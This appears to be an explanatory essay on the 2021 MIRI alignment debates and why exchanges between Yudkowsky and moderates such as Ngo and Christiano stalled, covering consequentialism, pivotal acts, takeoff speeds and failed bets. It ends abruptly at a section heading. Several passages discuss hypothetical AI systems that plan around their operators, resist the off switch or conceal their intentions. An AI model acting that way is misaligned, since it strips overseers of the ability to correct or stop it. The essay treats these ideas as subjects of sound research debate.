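# Why structured alignment debates between pessimists and moderates tended to stall

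## The recorded exchanges and where they stopped

In September 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, opened several channels on the chat service Discord, where its researchers debated alignment with colleagues from other groups. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. The conversations lasted about three months, and the logs run to nearly 200,000 words. Everyone involved took the danger of an AI catastrophe seriously, but they disagreed about how likely it is, and mostly still did when the series ended.

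Long-running disputes of this sort usually produce essays and replies written weeks apart. Nearly every message in these logs has a time stamp, so a reader can find the minute when an argument stopped making progress.

### The two camps

The pessimists were Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, who then ran it. They expect alignment to fail by default, with very high probability. The words "by default" matter to them. When Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a summary that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky objected that this amounted to lying down and dying, and Ngo added "on our current trajectory". Even so, when Ngo later asked whether the chance of unforeseen luck saving humanity was more or less than 10%, Yudkowsky said it was less.

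Ngo was one of the moderates, who think catastrophe is a real possibility but far from certain. Other moderates included Paul Christiano (who had led alignment work at OpenAI), Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Ngo opened the first session by agreeing that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs looks very difficult. He hoped that AIs only somewhat more capable than humans would do most of the work on the problem before anyone had to face its hardest version.

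### What they argued about

Within ten minutes, Yudkowsky had framed much of the discussion that followed. He expected that after someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, there would be at best three months to two years in which only a few groups had it. After that, too many people would have code that destroys the world if they turn it up. He concluded that one of the first groups must use its AGI to stop everyone else, which he calls a pivotal act. His stock example is a swarm of self-replicating nanomachines that melts every GPU, the type of chip on which AI systems run. He uses the example to convey how much power such an act would need, not as a proposal.

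Ngo suggested a gentler option, which was to have the AI make faster progress on alignment research than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this would require an even more dangerous AI, one that could write AI code and model human psychology in detail. Ngo replied that this seemed like a crux for him, meaning a belief that would change his conclusion if he changed his mind about it. The participants spent much of these sessions looking for cruxes, on the theory that two people who find one can stop arguing about everything else.

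The discussion kept returning to consequentialism, which here means choosing actions by their predicted outcomes, rather than the theory of right action in moral philosophy. Yudkowsky argued, roughly, that a plan strong enough to count as a pivotal act has to steer events through many obstacles to a narrow result. He thought a system could find such a plan only through a powerful search over possible courses of events, and that a system able to search that well would also find plans for getting around its operators. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars and finding that it can also drive blue ones, even though nobody asked it to.

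Ngo questioned the step from planning to danger. He described an AI that only writes down the best plan for a hypothetical situation, so it reasons about consequences without pursuing any of its own. Yudkowsky granted that such a machine would be a little safer if anyone could build it, but pointed out that giving it the real world as its "hypothetical" would turn it into the dangerous kind. In notes written between sessions, Soares explained the difficulty with an analogy that Yudkowsky liked. He compared a plan that works to a laser that refocuses in fog and corrects for mirrors in its path. In this analogy, humans who try to switch the AI off are another mirror, and alignment requires a laser that corrects for every interference except theirs.

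This rests on expected utility, the rule of multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, adding up the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. Yudkowsky thought that capable minds drift towards this rule, and he used bad trades to explain why. Suppose someone pays five apples for an item on Monday, trades it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. That person has lost an apple and gained nothing in return. He argued that training that removes such losses leaves a mind whose choices fit together as if it were following the rule, at least approximately, whether or not it ever does the calculation.

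The other large dispute concerned takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano had argued in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds", that it would be gradual by the standards of this debate. His test was whether world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to continue at roughly its usual rate until the world ended abruptly.

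In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano reasoned from a rate of progress. If some AI can transform itself in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and so would have got there first. Yudkowsky reasoned instead from thresholds, using the example of a nuclear pile, where each neutron sets off some average number of further neutrons. Raising that average from 0.999 to 1.001 takes hardly any change in design but completely changes the pile's behaviour. The speed of takeoff matters for alignment because a gradual one would give researchers years to practise on systems that are useful but not yet able to kill everyone.

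### How the series ran

Sessions were text chats in blocks of about 90 minutes, with a meal break between blocks. Soares moderated, and spectators read along and could comment during the breaks. Between sessions, Ngo summarized both sides in a shared document. Yudkowsky corrected single words in the summary of his side, such as changing "the" to "a" where Ngo had called consequentialism the core concept. In the introduction to the first log, Ngo, Yudkowsky and their editors describe the record as complete. They fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, moved some messages for clarity, and removed the names of people who did not want to appear. Bensinger published the logs as a chronological series in *2021 MIRI Conversations*, and MIRI calls them deliberately raw.

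Ngo and Yudkowsky held the first discussions, on 5, 8 and 14 September, mainly about consequentialism and pivotal acts. On the 14th, Ngo asked Yudkowsky for his biggest disagreement with Christiano's essay. Yudkowsky spent the late afternoon and evening writing a hostile section-by-section commentary on it, and at 10:15 p.m. Christiano joined the channel to argue back. They continued past midnight, by which time Yudkowsky had been debating, with breaks, since 11 a.m.

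Other people joined over the following weeks. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, discussed how an AI might conceal its intentions. Cotra joined on 20 September for two rounds on takeoff, and the researcher Carl Shulman had a session on trend lines and economic effects. An open discussion of technology forecasting lasted until 2 October.

Ngo had spent a lot of his debate "poking Eliezer about his views", as he put it in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* on 25 September, so he wrote out a positive case of his own. He and Yudkowsky finished on 4 October. Yudkowsky and Christiano resumed on 19 October and continued until 27 November, discussing near-term predictions and the evolution of human intelligence. MIRI (2021) published their first exchange on 22 November, before they had finished. Shah's conversation with Yudkowsky, held from 6 to 14 November, closed the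 series. It dealt with why an AI's abilities might carry over to new situations more readily than its good behaviour. In December, Karnofsky answered in writing an essay in which Yudkowsky had attacked Cotra's method of forecasting AGI from comparisons with biology.

In March 2022, participants took questions from the public on the forum LessWrong. That June, Christiano answered Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect doom with a list of where he agreed and disagreed. Karnofsky and Soares later worked through a single difficulty at length over Slack and published a summary they both agreed on in March 2023.

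### What counts as a stall

To say that a debate stalled is partly a judgement about what it ought to have achieved, so it helps to fix on signs that anyone can find in a log. An exchange has stalled, in the sense used from here on, when at least one of these is visible:

- a participant or the moderator says that the parties are going in circles;
- the subject changes while the point at issue remains unsettled;
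- the parties state their views again afterwards and the views have not moved.

Four such moments fall within the first ten days. The times are those in the logs.

| When (2021) | Who | Point at issue | How it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Sept, 14:32 | Ngo and Yudkowsky | Which kinds of thinking come naturally to a mind | Ngo says they have been "circling around" the topic; the session ends |
| 8 Sept, 14:25 | Ngo and Yudkowsky | Whether an AI trained to design nanomachines would also learn to model people | Ngo suspects they have "covered this ground before" and proposes other directions |
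| 14 Sept, 13:50 | Ngo and Yudkowsky | Whether expected utility theory has earned much confidence | Soares senses they are "going in a circle"; they move on to how governments will react |
| 14 Sept, 23:55 | Yudkowsky and Christiano | Why takeoff would be sudden | Christiano says the real disagreement yields few differing predictions; talk returns to economic growth |

The 8 September exchange is stronger evidence that the debate was going in circles than the 5 September one. On 5 September, Ngo may have remarked on circling only because he was tired. It was 11:30 p.m. for him, nine time zones away, and the two men agreed on a place to resume. On 8 September, Ngo had also been debating for more than three hours, but he identified a specific disagreement they were repeating from three days earlier, about how far human evolution is a guide to the training of AIs.

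The halt at 13:50 on 14 September is the clearest of the four because it shows all three signs. Ngo had asked for successful predictions made with expected utility theory, and Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong thing to ask for. After forty minutes, Soares suggested that each paraphrase the other. Yudkowsky said he would find that unusually hard. Ngo was happy to move on, since he had meant the question as a quick clarification. About an hour later, near the end of the session, Ngo said he had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views but added, "I haven't yet changed my mind much". He expected to move somewhat toward those views after thinking them over, but probably not most of the way.

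Christiano's side of the record looks similar. He reported a "main update" from his first night of argument, but it was about Yudkowsky's views. He had learned that Yudkowsky expected regulation and general sluggishness to keep AI profits down, and so did not expect anyone to come from nowhere with a hugely profitable AI, even if they could come from nowhere with one that ends the world. Christiano did not change his position on the substance. That night he told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky was overestimating how sharp a break AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, had been. Six days later, in his first message of a session with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said he still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump made by AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor.

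Yudkowsky moved no more than they did, at least in response to argument. When asked on 14 September how much Christiano's case for gradual progress had changed his views over the years, he said he could not remember it changing them at all. He added that AlphaZero and the rise of deep learning had changed them a good deal.

Shah, a spectator, changed his mind slightly after reading the log a week later. Yudkowsky had claimed that regulation would keep AI from transforming the economy before it became dangerous. Shah called the point fair and said it moved him somewhat towards a fast takeoff. On reflection he restated this more narrowly, saying he now expected less AI in wide use before the frightening kind arrived. The conversations were useful in other ways too. Ngo could describe Yudkowsky's position far better after three sessions than before, and Soares thought the discussions were going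 slightly better than he had expected. But the two sides' estimates of the danger moved closer together barely, if at all.

The logs contain the beginnings of three competing explanations for this. Yudkowsky's is that argument does not transfer the knowledge behind his view. He thought there was a great inferential distance between him and his listeners, meaning that they lacked many steps of background understanding, and he said repeatedly that they would need "homework exercises" he did not know how to set. By their meeting on 4 October, Ngo was asking Yudkowsky how to proceed at all, given that Yudkowsky thought explaining his model directly would be the wrong move.

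The moderates say the debates stalled because the pessimists' view was not testable. It predicted eventual catastrophe but ruled out very little of what the moderates expected to see before then, so neither side could point to anything in 2021 that would settle the matter.

The conversations may also have been badly set up. Ngo raised this a few minutes after the circle of 14 September, when he said the format was reaching diminishing returns. Yudkowsky disagreed. He thought somebody, possibly Soares, had to take on the thankless job of shutting down every digression into abstraction.

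## The pessimists' explanation: the knowledge behind the view does not pass through argument

About an hour into the first session recorded in Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo proposed examining what the thinking needed to do science and the thinking needed to take over the world have in common. Yudkowsky replied that he had not had much luck explaining this to anyone. He could barely teach some people how quantum mechanics works, or why scientists should use likelihood functions instead of p-values, and he called those topics shallow. He said the ideas behind his view of AI were much harder, and were among the things that "defeat my abilities as an explainer".

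If Yudkowsky was right, the debates stalled because the moderates heard his conclusions without the grounds for them, and it was reasonable of them to stay unconvinced. This explanation is worth taking seriously, since people in many trades know things they cannot put into words, and Yudkowsky was fairly specific about what his listeners lacked and how they might acquire it.

### Homework exercises

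Yudkowsky opened the session of 8 September with a story from the physicist Richard Feynman about students in Brazil. They had learned that "a medium with an index" polarizes the light it reflects, but had not realized that this applied to sunlight reflected off water. "Look at the water" became Yudkowsky's shorthand for moments when someone knows a principle but doesn't recognize an instance in front of them.

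Yudkowsky thought some children see from 1 + 2 = 2 + 1 that order never matters in addition, while others need to see it with apples and then again with money, because they don't carry the idea over. He remembered being young enough to add 3 to 5 by counting "5, 6, 7", and thinking that with enough cleverness the answer might come out as 7. He said that learning to see consequentialism is like that. He guessed that it takes homework exercises, and that he had needed fewer than most people because of a particular mathematical talent, which left him with little idea of which exercises to give anyone else.

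His account of how he learned it supports the guess. He had long known two examples of powerful search for outcomes, human intelligence and natural selection, but he grasped the general idea only when he wrote an unpublished story about time travel in a universe where history has to be consistent. Nothing in the story's time loop wants anything, yet events have to happen in a way that closes the loop. The people who built the machine die because they would otherwise have stopped it. After that he could think of steering towards an outcome without picturing a mind behind it. He later told people to imagine a paperclip-making AI as a broken time machine whose outputs happen to lead to more paperclips. He thought they had not grasped it because they had not worked on the same problems.

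In his 14 September discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky proposed an exercise in which one takes an agent, possibly a human one, whose choices supposedly cannot fit expected utility, and works out how to pump money out of it. He suggested doing this "a few dozen times".

The simplest case is an agent with circular preferences. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it likes better. It starts with A, and a trader makes it three offers.

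| Offer | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $1 |
| 2 | C | B | $2 |
| 3 | B | A | $3 |

The agent now holds what it began with and is $3 poorer. It is also willing to start again, so if it had $30 it would be broke after ten rounds. An agent that ranked A above B, B above C and A above C would be safe from this trader, because no series of upgrades could bring it back to where it started.

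Yudkowsky thought the same reasoning explains why minds treat some events as more likely than others. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. The buyer can avoid a certain loss only by valuing the two tickets at no more than $1 together, just as the probabilities of the two outcomes can't add up to more than 1.

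Anyone can follow these sums in a minute. Recognizing the same structure is harder when nobody has written the preferences down, and the repetition was supposed to help people do that. Ngo tried such a case, an agent whose concept of honour leads it to turn down money. Yudkowsky answered that "you" might be able to see honour as helping to steer towards some destination. By "you" he meant an observer, but Ngo thought he meant the agent, and they took twelve minutes to discover the misunderstanding.

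With more practice, someone could become very quick at spotting money pumps and still share Ngo's doubts about how far the theory applies to real AIs. The exercise shows what an agent with circular preferences loses to a trader who keeps making the right offers. It does not show that a real AI will meet such a trader, or that training will remove any circular preferences before the AI becomes useful.

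Yudkowsky had already tried to teach this in writing and said it had not been enough. He also described a regress that made teaching it harder. To show people why a capable AI would resist correction, he would have them try to design an agent that lets its operators press the off switch without trying to make them press it, and watch each design fail. But the exercise only works within the framework of expected utility, and people who get that far tend to conclude that they should build an agent without expected utilities. He compared them to inventors of perpetual motion machines who, when talked out of one design, come back with another so complicated that they can no longer follow the refutation.

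Ngo responded graciously and offered to switch from sceptical discussion to "learning-mode". Later that day he asked why a planning system could not be non-consequentialist about the plans it outputs, as the brain's visual cortex is about the objects it recognizes. Yudkowsky said that this felt like another "look at the water" moment and asked Ngo to predict his answer. Ngo predicted that Yudkowsky would say a system trained on feedback about its plans may learn to produce plans that earn good feedback instead of good plans.

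Yudkowsky's own answer was that Ngo was asking for "nonwet water", because a plan is a path to an outcome and the consequentialism is in the work of planning, whatever sort of system does it. Ngo's guess was a respectable argument, and Yudkowsky translated it into his own terms before giving his answer, but it was a different argument. This is probably the best evidence in the logs for Yudkowsky's explanation of the stalls. Ngo listened carefully and had already spent hours on the subject, yet when asked to state the idea, he stated a related one instead.

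### Deep generalizations

By 14 September Yudkowsky had a broader diagnosis. He thought the typical person in effective altruism, the movement many of his listeners came from, had no experience of using a deep generalization, which meant finding a simple structure, expecting it to cover cases that look nothing like the original ones, and turning out to be right. Such people had instead met those who blame capitalism for everything wrong with the world and can stretch the claim to fit anything. When Yudkowsky said that some instinct was consequentialist underneath, they thought he was doing the same thing. He had tried plainer language, such as "navigating a path through time", but it lost some of the technical content and people still misunderstood. Using such generalizations was a large part of how he knew what he knew, so he said that trying to convey the source of his knowledge "feels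 doomed".

At least one commenter on the published log understood what he meant, and called the concept an unusually fundamental part of good reasoning that many people on the forum were missing entirely. The commenter wrote that some theories generalize in a way a person can learn to recognize, and that anyone who has not noticed this sees a world full of narrow theories. The commenter apologized for also being unable to convey the idea, and advised taking classes in physics and economics and then looking for applications unlike the ones in the course.

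So Yudkowsky was not alone in having the experience he described, or in failing to pass it on. The comment supports his forecasts less strongly, because someone may be good at recognizing deep theories in general and still be wrong about how much this one implies for AI.

That evening he ran into the same difficulty over takeoff. At the end of his commentary on Christiano's essay, in Yudkowsky and Christiano, he wrote that a set of "intuitive generalizations from experience" rules out the smooth world the essay describes, and that he did not know how to convey them. He wrote that there would always be new arguments for smooth progress, and that he had tried and failed to teach people to stop turning to them. He saw no reason to believe that another long series of essays on reasoning, like his earlier Sequences, would do any better.

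Yet he had put a good part of these intuitions into words a few pages earlier. He objected to the inference that an earlier design with 95% of a technology should have at least 10% of its impact. He asked which earlier company had started with nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. He also asked where to find the paper that had all but one of the ideas behind Bitcoin and launched a currency a year earlier with a tenth of the transactions, and the chimpanzees whose spaceships get 10% of the way to the Moon.

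People can argue with a list like this by offering counterexamples or asking how he chose the cases. Argument can convey this part of the intuition, but it may not convey his sense of how heavily such cases should weigh against all the industries in which progress is gradual.

### Red cars and blue cars

The comparison with red and blue cars was Yudkowsky's main attempt to explain the central idea without homework. What a system learns about steering and braking from red cars doesn't depend on the paint. Its engineers could try to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but keeping blue cars out of the training would not by itself make it unable to drive them.

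In the argument with Ngo, red cars stand for science and blue cars for taking over the world. An AI that designs experiments has to choose actions for their consequences, and so would an AI planning to get around its operators. Yudkowsky granted that a system might drive red cars forever without driving a blue one, but he worried that very little would have to change for it to start: "if blue cars are fire, you sure are playing with that fire".

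Everybody accepts the point about cars because everybody already knows that paint has nothing to do with driving. Ngo doubted that science and seizing power are related in the same way, and the comparison gives him no new reason to believe it. He thought that live video and sound from a body the AI is piloting are very different from a file of results from the Large Hadron Collider, even if both count as sensory experience. He also described an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days. It might do excellent science but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because its training had never required a longer memory.

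Yudkowsky recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model, had been trained to attend to about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time and then coped with about 4,000. Ngo did not find this tenfold increase surprising. After seeing it, Yudkowsky would not have found a hundredfold increase surprising either, while Ngo would have been "a little surprised". The difference is small, but it concerns something researchers can measure. This suggests that some of their disagreement was an ordinary empirical one about how far abilities extend beyond the conditions of training.

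### Guessing which way the missing knowledge points

Yudkowsky suggested that listeners who could not acquire the knowledge might still work out which way it would move them. He argued that because Ngo did not know what goes into proving theorems, Ngo would imagine that ability as more separate from others, such as manipulating people, than it is. Knowing this about himself, Ngo could correct for it at once. Yudkowsky said that in Ngo's place, if he were told that some homework would change his mind, he would change it without doing the homework.

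Probability theory supports this form of argument. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after learning more, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a listener puts 30% on a sudden takeoff and agrees that only two stories about how AGI will work are possible. If learning that one story is true would raise their probability to 50%, and learning that the other is true would raise it to 70%, then 30% is already too low. Their probability should be between 50% and 70% before they find out which story is true.

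But the listener needs some reason to believe that every possible answer supports the same conclusion. Within minutes, Ngo pointed out that not knowing the mechanisms behind abilities can also make people lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the separate brain areas that serve them, would be too quick to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

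When Ngo and Yudkowsky met again on 4 October, Yudkowsky gave the argument in full with a better example, estimating how much computation an AGI will need by comparing it with the human brain. People know a lot about how brains and computers use electricity, so they can see that the power consumption of one is almost no guide to the other's. Comparing their computation looks more reasonable only because people know so little about either side. He called this matching "an unknown key to an unknown lock". Knowing anything specific about how the first AGI will use computation would make the comparison look worse.

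Ngo replied that learning specifics had moved him away from Yudkowsky's position. He had once been fairly persuaded by the argument that humans shot ahead very quickly by evolutionary standards, so AIs will too. Then he thought harder about how humans diverged from chimpanzees, and it seemed to him that part of the leap came from a sharp cultural shift, which would have no counterpart in the training of AIs.

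Yudkowsky said that AIs would have advantages over brains, because people can keep adding hardware to an AI but not to a brain. Ngo had looked into this argument, and it too had become less convincing to him, because in 2021 it was hard to improve a trained neural network by giving it more computation as it ran. Soares then said that Ngo was asking Yudkowsky either to back down from his claim or to clarify it. Yudkowsky said he did not know how to make the argument for exactly what Ngo cared about. He argued more loosely that complicated histories tend to contain sudden thresholds, and that only people who do not know the history imagine it as smooth. Ngo answered that humans would fill in whatever AIs could not yet do, which would smooth out the thresholds.

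A single honest counterexample, such as Ngo's, refutes the claim that any specific knowledge moves people toward Yudkowsky's view, but it doesn't refute the narrower point about brains and computation. Yudkowsky might say that Ngo had learned the wrong specifics, or too few of them, and he could be right. But a listener would already need the relevant knowledge to tell the right specifics from the wrong ones, and the argument was supposed to work without that knowledge.

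### What he would not say

Yudkowsky deliberately withheld some of the missing specifics. He told Ngo that he had particular ideas about how to reach AGI other than by stacking more layers onto existing networks, and that these ideas were part of why he distrusted the brain comparison. He did not want to publish them. If a theory of how to build AGI is true, he said, it is "a disservice to Earth to speak it", and if it is false, no sound argument can rest on it. He had applied the same rule to others on 14 September, when he said that anyone with real information about the breakthrough that leads to AGI should "tell very few carefully selected people".

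Secrecy is a separate obstacle from being unable to explain, though the two have the same effect on a public debate. Someone with a secret can share it privately with a person they trust, but privacy doesn't help someone who lacks the words. Secrecy also explains only part of the trouble, because nothing about money pumps or expected utility is secret, and Yudkowsky had tried for years to teach both. It mainly affects the arguments about how soon and how suddenly AGI will arrive.

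Readers of the logs can't tell whether an argument Yudkowsky is withholding is good or bad, so they can only go by his general reliability. He seems to have seen this problem, since he offered the argument about the direction of missing knowledge as a way around it.

### When to trust someone who cannot explain

In his 2007 essay "Expecting Short Inferential Distances", Yudkowsky argued that human ancestors, living in small bands, were rarely more than a step or two of reasoning away from their listeners. People still expect this, so they begin their explanations too far along. He recommended starting from something the listener already accepts and building from there, one step at a time.

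His claim about homework goes further, since it implies that some of the steps cannot be put into words. This is closer to what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. Polanyi summarized the idea as "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent some years working out when such knowledge deserves trust. Klein admired expert intuition and Kahneman was known for exposing its errors, but to their surprise they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, their 2009 paper, describes nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns who could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified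 the cues they were using. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and built a training programme for new nurses.

Early in his career, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Figures from the training school showed the assessments were close to worthless. He still felt certain after he learned this, and he named the feeling the illusion of validity.

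A person's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have real skill. Kahneman and Klein instead judge skill by how the person learned. Real skill requires an environment regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

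AGI forecasting does badly on both predictability and feedback. Nobody had built an AGI in 2021, and Yudkowsky himself said there are "only two major datapoints" for general optimizers, natural selection and humans. On his view, feedback about the most important claim would arrive once, and nobody would survive to learn from it. Kahneman and Klein class long-term political forecasts as effectively unpredictable, and predicting AGI's arrival looks more like that than like nursing.

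The progress of deep learning had provided some partial feedback, but Ngo and Yudkowsky interpreted it differently. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which an AI gets better at making itself better. AI then advanced quickly without it. Ngo concluded that powerful abstractions become messy in contact with the world, and that Yudkowsky should trust consequentialism less as well. Yudkowsky concluded that recursive self-improvement was a sound abstraction that applied to a later stage. He said his mistake was to argue about an interesting route to rapid progress while missing a boring one, which was to use a great deal of hardware. This feedback was much easier to reinterpret than the blood test result a nurse gets after misjudging an infection.

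The best defence of Yudkowsky is that he is skilled at something close to forecasting. Exercises with money pumps have right answers, and a student finds out at once whether the pump works. After enough of them, someone's snap judgement that a set of preferences is exploitable is probably worth trusting. It does not follow that the same person can tell what sort of mind a training process will produce. Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals with real skill at some tasks often have to make judgements in others where they have none.

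The moderates had no feedback from AGI either, so their hunches about it fail the same test. This is a reason for both sides to be less confident, especially the pessimists, who were more confident.

Late in 2021 Adam Shimi published a sympathetic study of Yudkowsky's claims, *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge*. One reader replied that the debates came down to "Trust me". In the reader's view, Yudkowsky had done homework that his listeners had not, and he could not tell them what it was. The reader imagined Einstein giving this answer in 1906 when asked how he knew special relativity was true. Einstein would have been right, but his answer would have justified only a small change in the questioner's view. Science, the reader added, "just is publishing the homework so people can poke holes in it".

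The objection is serious, because a sincere but completely mistaken theorist could say everything Yudkowsky said. Ngo had much the same worry when he compared himself to someone hearing George Soros explain events with his theory of reflexivity.

Shimi thought Yudkowsky was speaking in good faith, and that outsiders could check at least part of what he said. Shimi took deep knowledge to be a compressed account of which kinds of hypotheses turn out to be right. A sceptic could ask which past successes the account compresses and whether they can be recovered from it, then see whether it rules out much when applied to a new problem. Shimi admitted that this would be a lot of work. He also thought Yudkowsky taught in the wrong order, giving many examples and hoping people would see the pattern. Shimi expected that most smart people would do better with a description of the idea first and the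 examples afterwards.

Yudkowsky had held up Einstein as someone who reached the right theory largely by reasoning, but Einstein's history supports him less well than his admirers might like. As another comment under Shimi's post pointed out, Einstein spent more than a year pursuing a mistaken approach on the way to general relativity, and he gave it up partly because his calculations did not fit the observed motion of Mercury. Shimi conceded that Yudkowsky probably overstates the case, but maintained that reasoning had greatly narrowed the search. Researchers arguing about AGI in 2021 had no comparable observation to check their work against.

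This explanation does not quite cover Ngo's own position. After the log came out, he wrote that he understood consequentialism well enough to produce an analogy about as good as Soares's laser. He still found the idea less compelling than Yudkowsky did, and he did not know why. Yudkowsky might have a better grasp of the details and implications, in which case more homework could have changed Ngo's mind. Or they might have different intuitions about how far to trust high-level abstractions, so that Ngo already understood the idea but gave it less weight.

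## The moderates' explanation: the view gave no predictions that others did not share

People can check a forecast without understanding the theory behind it. Even if Yudkowsky could not convey why he expected disaster, he could still have predicted something in the next few years that the moderates did not expect. They repeatedly asked him for such a prediction in the autumn of 2021. By their account, the debates stalled because he had almost none to offer. He expected to see much the same things as they did until shortly before disaster struck.

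When an event occurs, the odds between two theories should shift by the ratio of the event's probabilities under each. If Christiano thought a development 60% likely and Yudkowsky thought it 20% likely, seeing it should triple the odds in Christiano's favour. If both thought it 60% likely, the odds should stay the same, however dramatic the event. So if two people's predictions differ only for the final year, nothing that happens before then should shift the odds between their theories.

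Christiano also complained that it was unfair for Yudkowsky to keep saying that events had proved people who reasoned like Christiano embarrassingly wrong. That is a claim about track records, and two people's track records can differ only if they made different predictions.

### "Caught flat-footed"

Yudkowsky closed his commentary of 14 September by comparing people who believed Christiano's essay to those who had believed Hanson in 2008 and who, he said, had then been caught unprepared by AlphaGo, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Christiano's first message in Yudkowsky and Christiano was an offer to bet. He thought any predictions Yudkowsky's views had implied for 2015 to 2020 were more wrong than right, and he wanted some bets about 2025 on the record.

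Yudkowsky asked Christiano what they would disagree about. Christiano expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. He predicted crappy coding assistants, then slightly less crappy ones, which would speed up programming a great deal before the end. Yudkowsky answered that his more confident statements were about a later stage, which he compared to rising out of the atmosphere, after the turbulence had subsided. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly say others would be surprised unless he was predicting something himself.

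Yudkowsky raised Codex, OpenAI's system for writing code, as an example. He said it had appeared suddenly at a high level and would improve in jumps, and asked what Christiano predicted differently. Christiano thought the first version was almost useless and would get better smoothly. A few minutes later, Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's theory now permitted the end of the world, given that a more primitive system had already written an asteroid game. Christiano said no, and that he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had misunderstood him or was being annoying for rhetorical effect. Yudkowsky replied that he knew this was not Christiano's view, but that he did not know what the view was, what concrete predictions followed from it, or which of them Christiano thought differed from Yudkowsky's.

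An hour later they returned to Codex, and Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. He might be willing to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's specific path. Christiano wanted to bet on whether revenue would be above or below a set amount, because only big jumps in value would surprise him. They considered scoring the smoothness of the income curve, but Christiano worried that this was unfair to Yudkowsky, since programmers might adopt a tool slowly even if its abilities jumped. Yudkowsky added that competition can keep income low for a very valuable product, and they never agreed on terms.

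Around midnight, Christiano and Yudkowsky found a prediction they disagreed on. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, compared with the usual 3 or 4%. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to achieve, but he could win a bet on it only if the world ended first, and he said such growth was compatible with his model. Christiano had already told him that he could accept a disagreement with no observable consequences. In that case, though, he didn't think Yudkowsky should claim credit for his own worldview's predictions or hold bad predictions against the other worldview.

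### What to put on the graph

Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff depended on a rate of progress. In his account, AI would overtake human researchers once it improved AI about as fast as they did. He asked Yudkowsky whether they could at least agree that the speed of the research community is measurable. Yudkowsky said "obviously not" and asked what the vertical axis of a graph would be. He had a rough feeling that something had gone faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but could not say what.

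Christiano offered two measures that he expected Yudkowsky to dislike: how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, and how quickly the quality of results, or the revenue, rises at a fixed level of spending. Yudkowsky said the first would be cool to measure but wasn't obviously relevant to anything important. Go seemed more promising because Elo ratings turn players' results into a single number. But Yudkowsky had no strong expectation about the graph of those ratings, so it was not yet a crux for him.

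A week later, in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's Go programs were perhaps five or six years ahead of the earlier trend. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had searched in hindsight for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano then recalculated. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and DeepMind put AlphaZero about 3,200 points above a program from 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five years, or 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for extra hardware and a rating method that exaggerates gains, he settled on about ten years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". He added that hindsight had not shaped his trend, because it came from a graph made in 2014, before AlphaGo.

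Ten years was a real concession, but neither man changed his larger view. Christiano thought rapid progress had been possible because so few people had worked on Go, and that AI would not be so neglected just before a takeoff. Yudkowsky thought people can always fit a smooth trend line to progress afterwards.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes readers who took up the same dispute when the logs came out. Matthew Barnett showed that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a program predicts text. The writer Gwern answered that nobody could have told from those scores when the models would become useful. Yudkowsky compared the gradualists' argument to a shell game, in which they point to a smooth score and then tell everyone to expect smooth progress in the abilities that matter. Christiano called this bogus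 and offered to make predictions about any other measure Yudkowsky named if he did not like benchmarks or dollars.

Gwern's point is good, because predicting a model's score doesn't tell us what a model with that score can do. But it doesn't answer Christiano's challenge to Yudkowsky. Someone who expects abilities to jump should be able to name some of those abilities, or at least say how often jumps will happen.

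### GPT-3 against a person at the tenth percentile

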